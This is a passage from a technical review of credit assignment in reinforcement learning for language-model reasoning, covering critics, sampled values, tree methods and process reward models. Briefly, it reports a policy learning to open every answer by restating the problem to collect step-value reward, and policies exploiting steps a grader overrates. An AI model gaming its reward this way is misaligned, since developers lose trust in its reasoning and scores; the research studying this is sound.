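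The critic's error grew over the course of an answer, while the error of the sampled values shrank. Late in training, the critic was off by roughly 0.06 to 0.10 on average, and the sampled values by about 0.03 at most. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied text that followed. Sampled values become more accurate towards the end of an answer because the outcome is closer to settled.

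Later work has found the same weakness in other models. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers from a model with 8 billion weights, chose nine points in each, and sampled 128 continuations from every point. They then checked whether the critic correctly predicted if the value rose or fell between neighbouring points. It was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic predicted a small rise. These errors matter even at λ = 1, because all the tokens in an answer share the same reward and any difference in their credit comes from the critic.

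*Hista and Numca* (2026) trained a critic on answers from a frozen policy and compared it with GRPO's baseline, the average reward for the question. The critic was no better than the baseline on questions it had not seen, and only slightly better after the first pass through the data.

### Repairing the critic

A critic may perform poorly only because it was badly trained. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model with 32 billion weights on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model's answers soon became short and its accuracy fell. The researchers found two faults in common practice.

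The first problem was the critic's starting point. Developers often begin with a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score complete answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. Its predictions therefore rise as an answer grows, so every token appears to improve the answer. GAE also adds later rises to each token's advantage, which gives the earliest tokens the largest advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens shortened the answers.

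The second fault was using λ = 0.95 to build the critic's training targets. The final reward's weight shrinks by 5% with each token of distance from the end and is 0.006 a hundred tokens back, so over most of a long answer the critic was learning mainly from its own predictions.

The proposed fix, VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO), first freezes the policy and trains the critic on the final reward alone. During reinforcement learning, the critic still learns from the final reward (λ = 1), while the policy's advantages use a lower λ. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6% to 49.0%, which compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. The gain over GRPO disappeared outside mathematics, with VC-PPO scoring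 48.8% and GRPO 49.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The policy's λ had a large effect on VC-PPO's score, which was 41.9% at 0.99 and 41.3% at 0.95, but only 29.4% at 1.0, where the critic is purely a baseline. At 0.99, the final reward contributes almost nothing to the credit of a token a thousand places from the end, so over most of a long answer the policy was trained on the critic's predictions. The repaired critic beat GRPO only when its predictions could bias the gradient. That bias could also push the policy towards text that the critic overrates, until further training corrects the critic.

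*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, builds on this recipe. It sets the policy's λ from the length $\ell$ of the answer,

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha\ell},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. A fixed λ looks ahead over a fixed number of tokens, which may be a whole short answer or a tiny part of a long one. With this formula, the look-ahead is always the same fraction of the answer. A model with 32 billion weights reached 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with about 5% for plain PPO, and beat DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, by more than 10 points. It did so in 5,000 updates, and no run crashed. However, the method also includes several changes that have nothing to do with the critic, such as extra imitation of correct answers and a looser limit on raising a token's probability, so the score can't be put down to better values alone.

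The lead may also be hard to reproduce. When Wang and colleagues trained smaller models on answers of up to 8,192 tokens, VAPO averaged 32.0% on seven sets of mathematics questions and PPO averaged 34.6%. With a larger model, VAPO averaged 37.6% and PPO 37.5%. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that VC-PPO learned faster than GRPO and RLOO at first but finished only marginally ahead of them, while a generative critic, which writes text to reach its estimate, kept its lead.

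Wang and colleagues changed the form of the critic's output. A standard critic predicts the value of each prefix afresh, so nothing ties one prediction to the next. But the true values obey Bayes' rule, since each new token is evidence about whether the answer will succeed:

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t}+\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(a_t\mid s_t,R=0)}.$$

The last term compares how often the policy writes the token $a_t$ in continuations that succeed and in those that fail. If the value is 0.5 and the token is twice as common in successes as in failures, the odds of success rise from 1 to 2 and the value rises to 0.67. Their critic, called Tracking-Value PPO or TPPO, outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final marks as before and needs no extra continuations.

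On the seven question sets, TPPO raised the average score from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In coding, a 9-billion-parameter model gained 7.0 points on average. These are large gains for a change to the critic alone. Because the main runs used λ = 1, the gains must come from less noise, not less bias.

The evidence that TPPO's critic can identify which steps matter is weaker. With the policy held fixed, it predicted the direction of change in value correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss function. Sampling noise in the reference values lowers both figures, but restricting the test to clearer changes raised TPPO's score only to 53.9%.

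Wang and colleagues also report that the advantage under TPPO matched the sign of the sampled reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than under PPO. At λ = 1 the advantage is the mark minus the critic's prediction, so when marks are 0 or 1, a prediction between 0 and 1 can't reverse the advantage's sign. Unlike TPPO's critic, PPO's can predict values outside that range, which may account for much of the improvement. A standard critic confined to the same range beat plain PPO, but TPPO did better still.

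*Privy to the Foil* (2026) goes further by giving the critic privileged information, which the policy doesn't have. This critic was much better than PPO's at choosing the most promising prefix from the same stage of different answers to a question. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect choice 100%, it scored about 50% at the last position tested, while PPO's critic scored 15%. But its predictions of how the value changed during the main part of the reasoning correlated with the sampled changes at only about 0.2, compared with near zero for PPO's critic.

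### Whether the verdict holds for long reasoning

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that ordinary critics can't tell a helpful step from a harmful one in answers of at most 1,024 tokens. The same has held for answers several times that length, where even critics modified to fix this problem make the distinction only weakly.

Their ranking of the methods has not held up as well. PPO beat GRPO in all four of their comparisons. In the longer runs of Wang and colleagues, PPO at λ = 1 scored about a point below GRPO with both main models, and PPO performed very badly at the default settings that Yuan and colleagues tested. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers. With more answers, GRPO's noise averaged out, and GRPO matched PPO at high λ and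 often beat it at low λ, where the critic's bias remained. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks, which is some evidence in favour of critics for long reasoning.

Critics also work when only one answer is sampled per question, where GRPO can't be used because it has no group to compare the answer with. *S3AC* (2026) cites two recent systems, SAO and CompactionRL, that train large models this way with PPO.

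It is unclear whether sampling would still beat a critic on long answers. Yuan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *Bringing Value Models Back* compare their critics with GRPO, RLOO and other versions of PPO, but none includes VinePPO. The critic that VinePPO beat was weaker than the best ones now available. Sampled values are probably still more accurate for single steps, and Wang and colleagues used them as the standard for judging critics. This evaluation took 5.9 million continuations for about 5,100 answers, far more per answer than a training run could generate.

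## The cost of sampling and how trees and segments reduce it

Estimating the value of every step by sampling continuations requires generating far more text than the answers themselves contain. Researchers have reduced this overhead by sampling from fewer points and by training on the continuations instead of throwing them away.

### The cost in tokens

Suppose an answer of $L$ tokens has $n$ steps of equal length, and the policy writes $K$ continuations from each of the $n-1$ boundaries between them. If continuations are about as long as the text they replace, one that starts after step $j$ takes $(n-j)/n$ of an answer. The extra text comes to

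$$K\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{n-j}{n}\,L=\frac{K(n-1)}{2}\,L.$$

With K = 9 rollouts from each intermediate step, the rollouts total about 40 times the length of the original answer if it has 10 steps, and about 445 times if it has 100. Sampling from the question alone takes another K full-length answers, but all the training answers to that question can share them.

Longer answers usually have more steps, so the number of continuation tokens grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. At 100 tokens per step, an answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 40,000 tokens of continuations, and an answer of 10,000 tokens needs about 4.5 million. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this growth as the reason VinePPO doesn't scale. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their experiments with long answers because they considered it impractical there.

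Training time can increase much less than the amount of text. Answers to MATH problems average about eight steps, so the formula gives 31 times the original text, but VinePPO's rounds took only two to five times as long as PPO's. A chip can generate many continuations in parallel, and part of each round is spent updating the weights, which extra sampling doesn't slow down. Once the chips are fully occupied, though, generation time grows in proportion to the amount of text.

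### What prefix caching saves

For every token, a language model computes internal vectors that it needs again when it writes later tokens. Most software for running models keeps these vectors in memory and reuses them for any request that starts with the same text, which is called prefix caching. Without it, the model would have to reread the prefix for every continuation. The prefixes are half an answer long on average, so the model would read $K(n-1)L/2$ tokens in total, as many as it writes. Each prefix of an answer contains all the shorter ones, so with a cache the model reads the answer at most once.

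Caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model has to generate, so the factor of 40 remains. Generating tokens is also slower than processing the prefix, because the model can process a whole prefix in parallel but must generate tokens one at a time. The cached vectors take up memory while the continuations run, and they become useless after each update because the new weights produce different vectors.

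### Fewer boundaries in better places

The amount of sampling is proportional to the number of inner boundaries, so it helps to sample only where the value is likely to change. Guo and colleagues do this in segment policy optimisation (SPO), which divides answers into segments that need not be sentences or lines. SPO-chain, their version for short answers, places a boundary after every five cutpoints, which are tokens that had a probability below 0.9 when the policy wrote them. A token with a probability of 0.9 or more can change the value by at most 0.1, so it is usually wasteful to sample nine continuations in a stretch without cutpoints.

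One example answer shows how splitting at cutpoints differs from splitting at line breaks. The problem involves selling 24 maple trees, but the policy multiplies the price by 600, the number of pine trees. The 6 is a cutpoint, and a 2 in its place could have led to the right product. The next line contains no cutpoints, but VinePPO would still sample continuations at its start and end.

SPO-chain also uses cutpoints to decide which tokens to train on. Its probability mask applies a segment's advantage only to the cutpoints in that segment and leaves the other tokens out of the update. Guo and colleagues tested the mask with SPO-chain and GRPO, training RhoMath on GSM8K with K = 9. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

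| | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The full method beat VinePPO's 53.4% and PPO's 50.1%, both from experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues. But GRPO with the mask also reached VinePPO's level, without sampling any continuations. SPO-chain beats GRPO by 9.3 points when neither uses the mask, but by only 3.1 when both do. On these short problems, training only on the tokens where the policy was uncertain therefore seems to provide much of the benefit of sampled values with less computation.

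The position of the boundaries also affected accuracy. Splitting by cutpoints gave higher accuracy than splitting at line breaks or into three equal segments, even though the equal segments required more sampling. A boundary every two cutpoints was slightly better than one every five, and one every hundred was much worse. SPO-chain also spent less time generating text than VinePPO. With the 7-billion-weight DeepSeekMath on MATH, it only matched VinePPO's accuracy, but it used far fewer boundaries.

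### Trees that serve both estimation and training

VinePPO counts how many of its continuations succeed and then discards them. Sampling in a tree allows each continuation to be used as a training answer too. In SPO-tree, the version of SPO for long answers, the policy writes six openings of a fixed length, six continuations of each opening, and six endings for each continuation, which gives 216 complete answers. Each segment is a node of the tree, its children are the segments that directly continue it, and the leaves are the segments that finish an answer.

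The values are computed from the leaves upwards. With $\mathrm{Ch}(m)$ for the children of node $m$,

$$\hat V(m)=\begin{cases}R(m) & \text{if } m \text{ is a leaf,}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1}{|\mathrm{Ch}(m)|}\displaystyle\sum_{c\in \mathrm{Ch}(m)}\hat V(c) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The advantage of a segment is its value minus its parent's, which is the average value of the parent's children.

A small tree might start from the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5?" The answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47, because six numbers are divisible by both. The policy writes three openings, then three endings for each opening.

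| Opening | Marks of the endings | Value | Advantage of the opening | Advantages of the endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5." | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | +1/9 | +1/3, +1/3, −2/3 |
| "No number counts twice, so add the two totals." | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −5/9 | 0, 0, 0 |
| "Add the two totals and subtract the multiples of 15." | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +4/9 | 0, 0, 0 |

The value of the question is 5/9, the average of the three openings' values. All the blame for the second opening's failures goes to the opening itself and none to its endings, because the endings didn't make the outcome worse. If openings and endings are equally long, the policy generates 12 half-answers to get nine whole ones, which is a third less text than nine independent answers would take.

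The saving over VinePPO is larger. For a three-segment answer, VinePPO with K = 9 generates continuations equal in length to nine answers but trains only on the original answer, which is a tenth of the total text. A tree method trains on everything the policy generates, but its value estimates vary in quality. In SPO-tree, the estimate for an opening segment is based on 36 graded answers, for a middle segment on six, and for a final segment on one. Guo and colleagues consider this allocation sensible because the outcome is most uncertain early in an answer.

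Training on 216 answers to one question at once could make the policy overfit to that question. SPO-tree therefore spreads the answers over eight rounds, with at most 32 per question in each, so the values are out of date by the later rounds.

Trees also increase the computation needed for the weight update, because ordinary training software processes each answer separately and so repeats the text that answers share. *AREAL-DTA* (2026) measures the potential saving by dividing the total number of tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the tree. If this ratio is $C$, processing shared text only once could avoid a fraction $1-1/C$ of the work. The small tree above has a ratio of 1.5, so a third of the work is duplicated. For SPO-tree with equal segments, the fraction is 60%. Avoiding the duplication is harder in training than in generation, because the software has to process the whole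 tree together while letting each token depend only on its own branch.

On GSM8K, SPO-tree came second to SPO-chain. Trees with four, six or eight branches at every level did about equally well for the same running time, though the smallest improved fastest at first and the largest ended with the highest score.

### Long answers and the length limit

Guo and colleagues then trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH with SPO-tree and with GRPO, limiting the text to about 2,000 tokens at first and later to about 4,000. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, under three token limits. Other researchers made DeepScaleR by training the same starting model with GRPO on more data and with limits of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens.

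| Limit in the test | Starting model | GRPO | SPO-tree | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 | 53.8 |
| 4K | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
| 32K | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 87.8 |

SPO-tree scores 11.6 points higher than GRPO at 2K, 7.6 points higher at 4K and 0.8 points higher at 32K. The last difference is four questions out of 500, which is well within the margin of error because a single score near 84% has a standard error of 1.6 points.

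Most of this pattern arises because the starting model often ran out of room at 2K, as shown by the 27-point rise in its accuracy when the limit goes from 2K to 32K. SPO-tree taught it to finish sooner, which helps under a tight limit but hardly matters under a loose one. Guo and colleagues also attribute the gain to more economical reasoning. In their example, both models answer the same problem, but the starting model checks its solution repeatedly while the trained model stops after one check. The results provide little evidence that SPO-tree enabled the model to solve problems it couldn't already solve with enough space. DeepScaleR did improve at 32K, perhaps because its training allowed longer reasoning, although it also had more data.

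The gain at 2K can't be attributed entirely to better credit assignment either, because GRPO was trained under the same limits but without the probability mask, which had added 7.9 points to its accuracy on GSM8K. The two methods had identical scores on the AIME 2024 competition at 4K and 32K, but the test has 30 questions and can detect only large differences.

### Shared openings in ordinary GRPO groups

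Answers sampled independently for the same question often begin with the same words, and GRPO already makes some use of these shared openings. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO is equivalent to a method that scores each shared opening by the average reward of the answers that contain it.

The first opening in the small tree shows why. GRPO subtracts the group average of 5/9 from each mark. Before any division by the standard deviation, the opening therefore gets +4/9, +4/9 and −5/9 in its three answers. These add up to 3/9, which is three times the +1/9 that the tree assigns. The opening's tokens and the text before them are the same in all three answers, so only the total affects the update. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally.

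The tree compares each ending with its own opening and GRPO doesn't, so each ending of the hopeless second opening gets −5/9 from GRPO and 0 from the tree. *LEAF* (2026), a method for models that process speech, arranges ordinary independent answers into a tree after sampling them and gives each stretch between branching points its own credit, with no extra sampling.

The amount of step-level credit GRPO provides depends on how much text the answers share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six answers per question and found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of answers. This is a weak test, since two answers that begin with the same word count as overlapping. More informatively, the shared portion of the answers grew sharply during training, as the answers became more alike.

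They also see a flaw in GRPO. In one of their examples, the best answer in a group shares its opening with two failures, so the opening's average score is below the group's. GRPO then makes the opening less likely, with triple the effect because the opening occurs in three answers. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's credit by the number of answers that share it. It beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and five benchmarks, and reached a higher validation accuracy in less than half the steps.

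However, the repeated counting is what makes GRPO's gradient correct on average. An opening that the policy writes often should have a proportionally large influence on the expected reward, and dividing by the count removes that proportionality. λ-GRPO therefore introduces some bias but gives rare openings a better chance. Trees differ because the policy writes a shared segment only once, and the method then copies it into many answers. SPO-tree counts each segment once. TreeRL divides the credit by the square root of the number of answers that contain the segment, which improved its average score by 1.9 points.

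### Trees against independent answers

Hou and colleagues compared trees with independent answers using a similar number of tokens. TreeRL first samples six answers to a question. It then picks the two lowest-probability tokens in each answer and samples two new continuations from just before each token, which gives 30 answers in total. If the branching points fall halfway through on average, this requires generating as much text as 18 independent answers. In their test, it took 22,268 tokens, 12% more than the 19,858 for 16 independent answers. At least one of the 30 answers was correct for 56.9% of questions, compared with 52.4% for the 16 independent answers. With random branching points, the figure was 54.8%.

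After training, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks with trees and 41.6% with independent answers. Two other models gained 2.1 and 1.3 points from trees. But TreeRL also trained on 30 answers per question, nearly twice as many. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of them, the average fell by 3.2 points, to about the level of independent answers. So for the same amount of sampling, trees helped mainly by providing more answers to train on, and each update then takes more compute. Sampling also took about twice as long, since the branches can't start until the first answers are complete.

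*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of answers at 16 but arranged them in four trees that branch where the policy is uncertain. In all 12 comparisons, average accuracy on ten benchmarks was higher than with independent answers, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. TreeAdv gives each token the average advantage of the answers that share it. By Sullivan and Koller's argument, this is equivalent to the credit GRPO already assigns at the first update, so the gains probably come from which answers the trees contain.

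A more direct test of step credit is to keep the trees and change only how the advantages are computed. Three groups have done this, using TreeRL, ROSE and DART, which are all in the table. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROSE, which uses eight answers per question. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DART, which also uses eight and trains models to run Python code while they reason.

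| Method and test | Credit relative to the question's average only | Credit relative to the parent segment as well or instead |
|---|---|---|
| TreeRL, 14B model, average of six benchmarks | 43.2 | 44.5 |
| ROSE, 8B model, at least one of eight answers correct, average of four benchmarks | 52.3 | 55.8 |
| DART, 4B model, AIME 2024 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| DART, 4B model, AIME 2025 | 61.7 | 65.6 |

Step credit raised scores by one to four points every time. ROSE's figure includes 0.6 points from a small adjustment in favour of short correct answers.

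The choice of branching points mattered about as much, but the three groups disagree on how to choose them. Branching at uncertain tokens instead of random ones raised DART's score on AIME 2024 from 66.8% to 73.5%. In ROSE, token uncertainty alone was hardly better than random choice, because the policy often splits its probability between words such as "can" and "need" that lead to the same reasoning. ROSE therefore branches where the likely next words also differ in meaning. It also starts about half of its answers from scratch. Without these, two of its three models did worse than with fully independent answers, presumably because the branches were too similar.

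### Shortcuts that bring bias back

VinePPO's estimates are correct on average because every continuation is a fresh, complete sample from the current policy. Several methods that reduce sampling by generating less text no longer guarantee estimates that are correct on average.

The most common way to reduce the cost of sampling is to limit the length of each continuation. SPO scores a continuation that reaches the limit as it stands, so it usually gets 0. The estimated value is then the chance of finishing correctly within the limit. Suppose one approach to a problem would lead to the right answer 90% of the time without a limit, but half of its correct continuations are too long. A cruder approach succeeds 60% of the time and always fits. The estimated values are 0.45 and 0.6, so training favours the cruder approach, which is the right choice only if users will face the same limit.

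Trees with few leaves per node give noisy value estimates and also distort the size of the credit. Each segment's result is compared with an average that includes that result, which halves the expected advantage with two branches and reduces it by a sixth with six. If every branching point has the same number of branches, only the scale of the update changes. In an uneven tree, segments at narrow branching points get too little credit relative to the others. ROSE's eight answers form four or five separate trees on average, so many of its values are estimated from only two or three marks, and with two marks the standard error can be as high as 0.35. However, DART gained little from more leaves. Estimating from 15 answers instead of eight, while still training on eight, changed its three scores by +0.1, +1.3 and −0.4 points.

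Choosing branching points after seeing the answer introduces another error if the original answer still counts towards the average. Suppose a token has a probability of 5% and leads to success 20% of the time, while the alternatives lead to success 80% of the time. The value before the token is 0.77. TreeRL would pick this point because the token was improbable, add two fresh continuations and average them with the original answer, for an expected value of 0.58. The improbable token makes up at least a third of the average instead of a twentieth, so the usual choice looks much better than average when it is only slightly better. DART has a related problem because it starts its branches by inserting a phrase that prompts the policy to write code, so its values include continuations that the policy would rarely have begun by itself.

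SPO-tree discards segments whose estimated advantage is zero. These segments would contribute nothing to the reward part of the update, but discarding them also exempts them from SPO-tree's penalty for moving away from the starting model. The formula divides each tree's total by the number of trained tokens that remain, so when nearly all of a question's segments have zero advantage, the few others get extra weight. Some estimates are zero only because of chance in sampling, as when a useful segment and its siblings all happen to succeed.

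None of these errors involves a learned grader, and their effect on the final policy may be small compared with the savings in computation. But the proof that the gradient is unbiased no longer applies to a method that introduces them.

### Agents that change their surroundings

DART's policy runs code, but DART can still branch from the text alone because its Python sandbox is stateless. Each piece of code starts fresh, and its output becomes part of the text.

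Other agents edit files, install packages or update a database. To sample from the middle of such a task, the software can save the files, the running programs and the database at each boundary, then give every continuation its own copy so that they don't interfere with one another. With 10 steps and K = 9, this requires 81 copies for each training answer, or more than 41,000 for a VinePPO batch of 512. The software can instead start from the beginning and repeat all the earlier actions, but this takes time and works only if the same actions always have the same results.

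Neither method works on live websites, because stock and prices change between visits, other people act on the same site, and no one can take back an email the agent has sent. Developers can train on a simulated copy of the site, but the values then apply to the copy rather than the live site.

Some methods, such as GiGPO, avoid resets by comparing the actions that independent attempts took when they happened to reach the same situation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriGRPO, which still branches, but only where an attempt is about to act differently from a successful attempt that passed through the same situation. It inserts the successful action and lets the policy continue. The table compares GiGPO, TriGRPO and Tree-GRPO, which branches at random, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Each cell gives the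 success rate and the number of tokens generated up to the best checkpoint.

| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8%, 413 million | 72.9%, 403 million | 77.6%, 376 million |
| Tree-GRPO | 86.7%, 583 million | 77.3%, 501 million | 77.3%, 491 million |
| GiGPO | 86.7%, 397 million | 87.6%, 360 million | 90.8%, 265 million |
| TriGRPO | 88.3%, 353 million | 93.8%, 338 million | 93.8%, 319 million |

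Random branching used more tokens than GRPO at every model size and did not help the largest model. GiGPO did at least as well as Tree-GRPO with far fewer tokens and without restoring any state. TriGRPO had the highest success rates, though its token counts exclude the work of recreating the environment for each branch.

TriGRPO matches situations by comparing only what the agent can observe, but the proof that inserting a successful action helps on average requires the two situations to be identical in everything that affects the outcome, including the number of moves left. Two kitchens may look the same but have the missing cup in different closed cupboards, so an action that worked in one may be useless in the other.

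## Three things a step score can measure: correctness, value and progress

VinePPO and the tree methods credit a step according to how often a model succeeds when it continues from there. A teacher marking an exam instead checks whether each line is true and follows from the lines before it, whatever the student writes next. The two measures usually agree, but some common types of step score well on one and badly on the other.

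A step's correctness is 1 if the step contains no error, given the question and the earlier steps, and 0 if it does. It doesn't depend on who continues the answer. Value and progress do, so both need a stated policy, here written μ:

$$\text{value}=V^{\mu}(s_{t+1}),\qquad \text{progress}=V^{\mu}(s_{t+1})-V^{\mu}(s_t).$$

Progress is another name for the advantage under μ. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, and that a value model should predict future success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should reward progress instead.

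### Four hard cases

The first three steps below could come from answers to the question "How many diagonals does a 12-sided polygon have?" Each corner has 9 diagonals, so the answer is 12 × 9 ÷ 2 = 54. The fourth step comes from a harder problem, counting the different necklaces of 12 beads in two colours. The chances of success are invented.

| Step | Correctness | Chance of success before | Value (chance after) | Progress |
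|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Each corner has 10 diagonals." | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| "The angles add up to 1,800 degrees." | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| "We need to count the diagonals of a polygon with 12 sides." | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Average, over all rotations, the number of colourings each one leaves unchanged." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is wrong, but the policy often finds the error by testing the rule on a square. The second is true but leads the policy into a calculation with angles. Value and progress therefore both rank the first step above the second. The restatement has the highest value in the table although it achieves nothing. The last step is the key to the necklace problem, but this policy can't complete the rest of the solution, so value and progress are both zero.

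Wrong steps with a high value are common in practice. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) show a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step, from which a model still reaches the right answer. They also sampled continuations from 1,000 steps that people had marked, and some steps marked as wrong led to a correct answer at least once. A continuation can also reach the correct answer without correcting the error. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct final answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. A substantial share contained faulty reasoning, and this share was larger for harder problems.

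Whether a high score for a false step is a defect depends on what the developers want. If only the final answer matters, an error that the policy reliably repairs does little harm, and its value reflects that. Setlur and colleagues argue that a policy may even need to write trivial, repetitive or incorrect steps to find the answer. But if people will rely on the reasoning, the high score is a fault. Sampling more continuations doesn't correct it, because that only estimates the same value more precisely.

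In one training run, Setlur and colleagues added the value of each step under another model to the usual reward, and the policy learned to begin every answer by rephrasing the problem. One of these answers then gave 104,005 as the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25, when the correct number is 12,650. If training could compare every possible next step from a prefix, value and progress would produce the same update, since they differ only by the value of the prefix, which is the same for all those steps. With a limited number of samples, a restatement gets a positive reward under value and about zero under progress, so a policy rewarded for value may settle on restating the question before it finds anything better.

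### Rollouts that label data for a grader

VinePPO uses the counts from its rollouts directly in the policy update. Developers who instead use rollouts to label training data for a process reward model still rely on a learned grader.

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built such a grader without human labels. Two models wrote 15 solutions each to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH, which left about 440,000 solutions after the removal of duplicates. From the end of each step, a separate model called the completer then wrote eight continuations. With $N$ continuations, of which $m$ reach the right answer, the step can receive either of two labels:

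$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m\ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } m=0,\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{m}{N}.$$

The soft label estimates value as VinePPO does, but for the completer instead of the policy. The hard label is meant to infer correctness from value, on the assumption that a sound prefix can lead to the right answer at least sometimes and a flawed one never can. With eight continuations, a prefix whose true value is $v$ gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-v)^8$, which is 94% at a value of 0.3, 57% at 0.1 and 15% at 0.02. The false statement about diagonals would almost certainly get a 1, and the sound step in the necklace problem would get a 0.

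Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained the grader on hard labels and used its scores as the reward in PPO, with one reward at the end of each step. The accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a learned outcome reward model, which scores only complete answers, reached 81.8% and 31.3%. With a second policy, the step grader also led to higher accuracy than the outcome model, by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH. Both methods used learned graders, so these results don't show how the step scores compare with a plain check of the final answer.

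The labels were finished before reinforcement learning began, so the grader had to generalise from them to whatever the policy generated later. The policy could therefore gain reward from steps that the grader overrated.

### Finding the first error by binary search

Labelling all $M$ steps of a solution requires $k$ continuations per step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the total with OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first error. Earlier work with human labels had suggested that a grader needs no labels beyond that point.

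The method starts from a solution with a wrong final answer and samples continuations from its midpoint. If at least one succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If all of them fail, the search moves to the first half. In Luo and colleagues' example, a quarter of the continuations succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so step 7 contains the first error. With $k$ continuations per test and $M$ steps, the total number of continuations grows with $k\log M$ instead of $kM$. A 16-step solution with eight continuations per test needs about 32 continuations instead of 128.

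Luo and colleagues assume that the tests make no mistakes, but the tests can be wrong in both directions. If step 3 is wrong and the completer repairs it once when continuing from step 8, the search moves to the second half and never returns to step 3. On hard problems, the tests are also likely to reject a sound prefix, since eight continuations from a sound prefix with a value of 0.1 all fail 43% of the time.

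OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations in a tree and starts new searches from them. It favours continuations that reach a wrong answer from a high-value prefix, since these contain mistakes the model should have been able to avoid. This produced 1.5 million labels. Luo and colleagues used the grader trained on these labels to help choose among finished answers and didn't train a policy against it. With the grader, Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%.

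### Rollout labels against judges and people

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how well graders trained on different labels find errors. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a language model with 72 billion weights that checked each step directly. They also trained graders on the *Math-Shepherd* data and on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels.

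The test was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the first wrong step, and the share of sound solutions in which it finds no error. The last column of the table shows a different test, in which the grader picks one of eight answers and only the final result counts.

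| Labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judge model, new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

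Human labels gave the best ProcessBench average with the least data, and rollout labels gave the worst. The fairest comparison is between rollouts and the judge, because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels were for different solutions, which could explain part of their lead.

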